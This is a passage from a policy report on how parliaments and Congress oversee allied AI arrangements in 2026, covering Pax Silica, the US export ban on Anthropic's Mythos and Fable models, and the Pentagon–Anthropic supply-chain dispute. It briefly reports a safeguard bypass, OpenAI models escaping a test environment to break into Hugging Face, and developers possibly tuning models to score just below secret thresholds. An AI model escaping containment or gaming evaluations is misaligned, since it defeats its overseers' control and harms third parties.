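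No parliament is known to have voted on either text. In the EU, where the process is best documented, member governments examined the declaration closely. France wanted to know how much control the Council, where those governments sit, would have over the EU's part. The European Commission promised to keep the Council regularly informed and seek its guidance before meetings, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It also said that the declaration was "not legally binding" and left the EU free to make its own rules.

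EU member states' ambassadors approved the EU's participation in Pax Silica on 3 June 2026 without discussion (Agence Europe, *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative*, 2026). Ministers were due to adopt the decision on 8 June, also without debate, and the Commission signed on 25 June.

The European Parliament held no debate before the ambassadors' approval, and the Commission published no assessment of the likely effects, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026). Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires Parliament's consent to an international agreement when it covers a field in which Parliament shares the power to legislate. Parliament shares that power over computer chips, and it helped to pass the European Chips Act of 2023. But Article 218 covers only binding agreements, so Parliament could have refused these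 commitments only if they had been binding.

### Britain's statements with Canada and Norway

Two British texts from autumn 2026 are less ambitious but closer to the work of an allied AI project. In November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore developing, testing and adopting AI for defence together, through a British task force called RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. Their statement, published by the Cabinet Office, says explicitly that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The 2010 Act applies only to treaties that bind Britain in international law, so Parliament had no 21-day period in which to object.

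Under their October partnership, Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports on AI security through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the Cabinet Office. Those reports would presumably come under originator control, so British overseers might need Canada's permission to see Canadian reports. The partnership could therefore extend the secrecy rules of intelligence to the results of AI safety tests, which legislators might otherwise expect to read.

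### What American law requires the executive to report

The United States has gone further than Britain, Australia or the EU in requiring its executive to report non-binding instruments. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress the text of executive agreements. Congress extended the act to non-binding instruments in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023.

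Each month the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of newly concluded, qualifying non-binding instruments, along with the legal authority for them. The State Department must also publish most of them, normally within 120 days. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee requests it in writing.

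The law entitles Congress to information, usually after a document is signed, but gives it no power to reject the document. The executive decides which documents count as significant. A committee chair can override that judgement by asking about a document, but must first have heard of it. The public version can leave out classified texts.

The largest gap in the law is its exemption for non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The law probably covers Pax Silica, because the State Department runs it, but probably not a non-binding arrangement between defence departments under Pillar II or a similar deal between intelligence agencies. An administration could therefore keep the founding memorandum of an allied AI project off the monthly list by having the Pentagon sign it. Congress's defence and intelligence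 committees might still learn of it through their ordinary oversight, but the rest of Congress might not.

### Whether texts that bind nobody need a vote

Governments have a reasonable case for not giving parliaments a say in such texts. A country can drop a non-binding instrument at any time, and the next government inherits no legal duty. Ministers sign many of these instruments, and a compulsory vote on each would take time from more important business. It might also push ministers towards unwritten understandings, which are even harder to examine. The legislature must still approve any new money or law arising from the declaration.

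Verfassungsblog argues that a country can become dependent without accepting any legal duty. Pax Silica has a proposed $250 million minerals fund and a training scheme with Stanford University. Once European governments have paid into the fund and European staff have trained to American standards, leaving becomes harder. Countries that stay outside may also seem less reliable partners when chips are scarce. Each step looks too small for a parliamentary vote, and nobody assesses the steps together.

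Much of this is still a forecast. The fund is small by chip industry standards, and Europe depended on American and Asian chips long before June 2026. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* explains that supporters saw joining as the realistic way to influence the rules of a supply chain Europe cannot replace, while critics feared it would lock Europe into American technology and export controls.

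The worry about one-sided promises seems better founded. The Commission joined on the understanding that an August 2025 joint statement with Washington guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and planned to ask for confirmation. The United States can drop that promise as easily as the EU can leave Pax Silica, but Europe would lose far more. Nothing in the declaration limits American export controls, which Washington used that same June in an order affecting allies' access to frontier AI.

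AUKUS is stronger evidence that a country can commit itself before it is legally bound. Australia cancelled its order for French submarines because of a non-binding statement, and the treaties came later. The three leaders who made the statement have all left office, and each country has since elected a government of a different party, yet the pact has survived. Defenders can fairly call that democratic approval, since the winning parties openly supported the pact. But Australians who opposed AUKUS had no major party to vote for, partly because Labor had decided its position in a day.

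Verfassungsblog suggests that the Commission publish an assessment of what Pax Silica has become, and either reclassify it or voluntarily ask Parliament to debate it. The assessment would usefully look at money, staff and institutions instead of the document's label. However, the Commission, which signed the declaration, would itself judge whether it needed Parliament's consent. A parliament could protect itself better by attaching a condition to its budget that bars ministers from committing money, staff or computing power to an allied AI project before a vote, whatever they call the agreement.

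## American control of allied access to frontier AI in 2026

A parliament can stop its own ministers from committing money or staff to a partnership, but it has little influence over a technology that another country controls. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners, including allies, from two of the world's most capable AI models. No allied legislature could have blocked this with a vote, and the US government published no explanation.

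The US government was dealing with American companies, not an allied AI project, and it had not given other countries a say over the companies' models. But the case shows what allied legislatures can do when one country controls the technology. Members of an allied project could end up in the same position if its laboratory, computers and contractor were all American.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

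President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. Trump cited no particular statute, only his authority under the Constitution and the law.

He gave officials 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers, which would work roughly like this:

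1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It names the agencies that officials must consult, but mentions neither Congress nor allied governments. It also leaves "trusted partners" undefined, so it is unclear whether a British hospital, for example, would qualify.

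The order relied on money Congress had already approved, so Congress had no new funding request to reject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for a clearinghouse for software flaws, one of the order's main creations.

The public may have lost a source of information in the same month. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, much as AISI does in Britain. On 26 June Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd, a Republican who supported giving the NSA a role, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

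### An export ban with ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. The company therefore gave Mythos only to selected organisations, including some in more than 15 countries. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. The US government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

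Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

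Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company orally about a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export regulation that covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

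Both grounds were open to doubt. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never receive the model's weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the new reading "a considerable stretch". It also calls it odd that Lutnick applied a regulation about a few hostile countries to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

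Congress was already considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. If the department needed the bill to do this, it acted before Congress had voted to give it the power.

The decision also bypassed much of the executive branch. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. The State Department, which is responsible for relations with allies, therefore had no formal chance to object to a ban on all of them.

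The government did not publish the letter. Bloomberg did so on 16 June, after obtaining a copy.

### What allied governments and parliaments could do

Britain spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At the G7 summit in France that Monday, several governments discussed with Lutnick whether "trusted partners" could have access. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (Rose, Rinke and Payne) reports that these partners might have been countries or companies. President Macron raised the idea again on Wednesday with other leaders and technology executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ministers and executives held all these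 talks in private, so legislators could only ask about them later.

The House of Lords discussed the American export controls on 16 June, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister told peers that AISI had tested both models before release and that the government was "in touch" with Washington. Asked whether the Americans would lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the problem, she declined to discuss another government's export decisions. She did not say whether Britain had received any warning.

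One peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, and asked for a law letting the institute delay dangerous models. The minister preferred to leave regulation to the bodies that already supervise each industry. The proposed law would have given Parliament some control over what companies release in Britain, but it would not have helped with this dispute, because a country can keep a foreign model out of its market much more easily than it can make another country supply one.

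On 7 July, a week after the ban ended, Singapore's digital ministry replied in writing to an opposition member of parliament who had asked how the government would protect access against further American restrictions. The ministry said that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access and that Singapore should be "realistic" (MDDI, 2026). It planned to use several suppliers and make the most of models that remained available. The ministry was candid about how little a small ally could do. Singapore had been among the first signatories of Pax Silica but had not received an exemption.

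The European Union signed Pax Silica on 25 June, while the ban was still in force. If the European Parliament had had a vote on the declaration, it could have demanded access to the models in return for its approval. The demand might well have failed, since Europe's signature mattered less to Washington than the bank data had in 2010.

Legislatures could still fund alternatives. The British minister listed £1.6 billion for domestic AI companies and hardware. This might make another ban less damaging, but the sum is small compared with Anthropic's recent valuation of $965 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

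### How the ban ended and OpenAI accepted a limit

Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated daily and in private. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the organisations were listed in an annex to his letter. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so this first relaxation gave most people in allied countries no access.

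Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for its current and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

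Fable began to return worldwide on 1 July, but foreign access to Mythos 5 remained more limited. Anthropic had clearance to supply American organisations and would "coordinate with the government" before adding international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Allied lobbying may have helped end the ban, but the public reasons concerned Anthropic's promises and the risk of misuse.

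While the ban was in force, the White House obtained a similar result from OpenAI without using any legal power. Its cyber security and science policy offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was not the company's preferred approach. The limited release began on 26 June and the public one on 9 July.

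OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, a member of the House asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler made the same connection, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The export powers gave the US government much of what a licensing system would have provided, without a vote in Congress to create one.

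### What Congress learned, and when

Members of Congress wrote to the administration several times over the summer. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for the legal basis of the ban, the evidence behind it and the criteria for lifting it. They wanted an answer by 26 June and offered to attend a classified meeting, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office.

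Kessler testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee after the ban had ended. He said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said that CAISI, not his bureau, was responsible for assessing models.

The hearing was about the bureau's budget, which gave Congress some power over the bureau. The bureau wanted its enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Members could make the increase conditional on the bureau publishing rules, which no allied parliament could do.

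In a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the administration had been using powers delegated by Congress and that it was "essential that it keep Congress fully apprised". They asked which officials made these decisions, by what standards and under what law, and how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users. One signatory, Mark Warner, was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and may have received classified briefings, but he was still asking for a public account of basic procedure.

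### A testing framework that only companies could read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Trump's June order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

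Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed companies on 4 August. Both accounts could be right if the text changed after the draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing.

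The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. An ally's parliament therefore could not find out whether its country's hospitals or testers would get early access.

On 9 September, 28 groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. They argued in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that Congress needed full access to it while writing its own AI rules, though they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. This was a modest request for second-order publicity, since the groups wanted to know the rules for testing rather than the results of each test.

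### Britain's testers left out

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting the UK's AISI test it first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations got access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. The White House reportedly asked for American agencies to test first, but this is unconfirmed. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

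In June the minister had cited AISI's early access to reassure the Lords. But the access depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and Parliament had passed no law requiring it. If the company was responding to a White House request, American officials could take away a British institution's access without making any decision that either legislature could review.

AISI's loss of access to restricted models matters because its published findings give MPs information about frontier models that does not come from the companies or from Washington. This is true even if restricted models pose less danger to the British public than models on general release. American testers might share their results instead, but probably under originator control, meaning Britain would need American permission to pass them on.

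### Oversight moves closer to the president

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump signed another executive order and an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. Neither needed a vote in Congress. Trump posted the accord on his social media site and called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting.

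Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part in the accord. Each promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, under the text, these steps could later become law. Unless that happens, the auditors' reports would go to directors, who answer to shareholders rather than to voters.

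The law that requires the executive to report some non-binding instruments to Congress would not have required it to report the accord, because the law covers only understandings with foreign governments. Allied parliaments had even less claim to be told, although their citizens use the covered companies' models every day.

Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which may be the same body. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Because an intelligence chief leads it, the congressional intelligence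 committees may be able to follow its work. This will probably be harder for the rest of Congress, and harder still for allied legislators.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, by November called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also moved closer to the White House. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Kessler had told the House that the centre assessed frontier models, so its independence affects how far Congress can trust those assessments. Congress can also question Commerce officials more easily than the president's advisers, who often decline to testify.

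### The arguments for speed and secrecy

The administration had good reasons to act quickly in June. Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could use it. A public consultation would have alerted attackers to a bypass that still worked. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear process set out in law.

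The danger looked more serious in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three incidents involving its own models.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. Companies may also share more about unreleased models when they trust officials to keep the details private. Kessler argued more broadly against detailed rules, saying that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security.

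The critics' best argument is that the ban was too broad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it covered people in allied countries who were using the models to protect computer systems. The five senators warned that allies who could lose access without notice would turn to Chinese models. One Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the ban, which shows what investors expected but not that allied governments changed suppliers.

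Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Nobody has shown this, and the reported bypass gives another explanation. But secret standards make the suspicion difficult to disprove. If officials had published their criteria beforehand, they could have shown that they were treating Anthropic as they would any other company.

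The argument from urgency is much stronger for the first few days of the ban than for the framework, which officials had two months to write. They could have explained who reviews a model, how a company can appeal and whether allied testers may take part without revealing how to attack a computer. Keeping those rules private mostly protected officials from having to defend them to Congress and to the allies who depended on the models.

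## AI companies as government contractors

In June 2026 the US government limited what Anthropic could sell to foreigners. In February the two had fought over whether Anthropic could limit what the government did with its models. An allied AI project that hired a private laboratory could face the same dispute, with several governments as the customer.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select and attack a target without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted both bans for about two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions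 for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a weapon alone, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

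Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Labeling a supplier too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with treating it as too important to lose. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

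The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws. It shut Anthropic out of the Pentagon's sensitive systems, both as a direct supplier and through other contractors, but negotiations continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract language, writing that "we are very close here".

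### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts, because only the federal appeals court in Washington may review decisions under the newer law.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the district court in California, struck down the designation made under the older law. That law, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found no good evidence that Anthropic would do this, or that it could. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see how officials used it, alter it or switch it off. Its two bans were written promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic, which Michael's memo had linked to the company's statements in the press.

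Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had not given it a hearing first. She also held that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic trains limits into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. He did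 not doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

The two definitions explain much of the difference, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law. But the judges also read the facts differently. The government's briefs in California relied repeatedly on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff used the ordinary commercial version. The operation abroad was reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it,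 but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

These incidents seem to be weak evidence that Claude would fail in a crisis. The majority's better argument was that the Pentagon would need each new version of Claude, and that Anthropic would decide what to train that version to refuse.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

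On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

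A victory might not bring the work back. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Congress had little part in this. The older law requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees and explain the decision. Hegseth notified them by letter as he made the designation, without saying what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Legislators could learn more from the lawsuits, which put Michael's memo and months of private emails on the court record.

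### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause letting the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI supplies them only through the cloud, not on devices that might guide a weapon. It also runs, and can update, its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers). The company says this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. The red lines include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

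Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". But OpenAI, though it conceded the broad wording, kept a technical means of checking. Anthropic had no such means in its military models and could not enforce its ban. On the appeals court's reading, software that can block a military user looks closer to "manipulating" a product than a contract clause does. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement anyway, which suggests that it objected mainly to a company claiming the right to refuse.

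OpenAI's safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that in June Trump barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. If the ban covers classifiers, OpenAI might need permission to tighten them.

The Pentagon has also adopted Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Michael said relying on one company's model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. He has a point about quality, since the leading model changes every few months. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to replace one that objects.

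### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. People who admire Anthropic's two bans might feel differently about a company that refused to let its model help defend an ally Congress had voted to arm.

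A weakness in this view is that the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret. For years the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk with the approval of a secret court. An appeals court held in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the collection, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed it to the public. Until that ruling, a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses" would have given little protection.

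Anthropic's supporters see a supplier's refusal as a useful check when legislatures have not acted. American agencies can buy location data about citizens from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn millions of such records into a file on each person. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop most of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers and from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

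One company's refusal rarely stops the government from getting what it wants. After the attacks of September 2001, the telephone company Qwest reportedly declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. Other companies handed theirs over, and the public learned of this only in 2006. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon still got a model for "all lawful purposes" the same week, but the refusal started a public argument about what those purposes should be.

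The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief for Anthropic, has argued that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. A statute would bind every supplier and every administration. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. Legislators would have to debate a statute in public, and voters could punish them for the result.

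This seems the best of the three answers, and it would make Hegseth's answer more defensible, because "lawful" would then refer to what Congress had decided about AI. But it works only if Congress is willing to legislate and can find out whether the military obeys. Until then, a company's public refusal has some value as a warning but much less as a substitute for law.

### What a contract keeps from overseers

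A senator investigating whether an AI model helped the military choose the wrong target would need records from both the military and the company that trained the model, because neither has them all. The military classifies its officers' questions and the model's answers, and the company treats its training records as trade secrets. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but Michael still described Claude as a "black box".

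Freedom of information law does little to help the public oversee AI contractors. The American act covers records that federal agencies hold, but generally not a contractor's own files. Agencies can withhold classified papers and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, they no longer have to show that releasing business information would do the company substantial competitive harm. British law also protects commercial interests, though officials must weigh these against the public interest. It fully exempts information that comes from GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies.

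The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can usually examine a contractor's records on a large negotiated contract. But the Pentagon made its 2025 deal with Anthropic as an "other transaction", a type of agreement outside most procurement rules. Such agreements must normally let the office see the company's records if they are worth more than $5 million, but officials can waive this requirement, and some companies new to government work are exempt.

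Even auditors with full access can see only the records connected with the agreement. AI companies train their general models with investors' money, often before they sign an agreement with the government, so auditors may have no right to the records that matter most for safety. Auditors also tend to examine whether the public got what it paid for, and Britain's National Audit Office is not allowed to question the merits of a policy.

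A government could buy wider rights, but the Pentagon has struggled to decide what it wants. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property in military AI, and within five months it was in a dispute with Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the dispute showed that the Pentagon's strategy was conflicted.

Officials who understand the technology have often worked for AI companies or later join them. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief, as part-time lieutenant colonels. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at Britain's AISI, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

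Governments could hardly test frontier models without people who have worked at AI companies, and moving between industry and government is not evidence of bias. American law bars former officials from lobbying on particular matters they handled, but it does not usually stop them from taking a job with a supplier. A parliamentary committee looking for an independent expert may find that most candidates have worked, or will later work, for one of the companies it is investigating.

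### DuPont's one-dollar fee

The wartime atomic bomb project also depended on a company with expertise the government lacked. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state. Its executives were reluctant, partly because a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had helped to brand arms makers as "merchants of death". The company agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave the government the patents.

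The story shows how little oversight an audit can provide. Government accountants disputed a third of a dollar while almost no one in Congress knew what the plant was for. DuPont's board knew little more. Groves recalled in his memoirs that its directors approved the contract without turning over the papers in front of them.

The government did get control of the work. DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over, and the reactors kept running because the government owned them. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, by contrast, it had to replace Claude with other companies' models. DuPont also had no other customer for plutonium, whereas Anthropic sells its models around the world. Even the full $200 million would have been tiny beside Anthropic's valuation, so the company could afford to lose the contract. The greater danger was Hegseth's threat to its business with other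 companies.

A government that owned a frontier model could use it without negotiating with its maker. People who want elected governments in charge would welcome that, but it would also prevent the kind of public quarrel that alerted Congress in February. The US government, which answered to voters at least on paper, owned the Hanford nuclear site and kept it far more secret than Anthropic is.

### Whom a laboratory answers to

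Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The buyers will not control its board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public mission against shareholders' profits.

This makes it easier for Anthropic to turn down profitable work on principle. The trustees have a duty to consider the public's interests, but the public does not elect them, and neither investors nor voters can easily overrule them if they choose badly.

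Other laboratories have different owners but a similar gap. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted promises about safety and control before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Voters in those two states therefore have an indirect influence over the company that voters in the other 48 states and in allied countries lack.

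### One contractor and several governments

Under Forethought's design, the allied AI project would also hire a private laboratory, probably an American one. If the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the members would have to agree on whose law applied. They could let each government follow its own law, which would leave the strictest members paying for uses they forbid, or they could apply the strictest member's law to everyone. The US government would be very unlikely to accept a limit from the Dutch government that it had refused from Anthropic.

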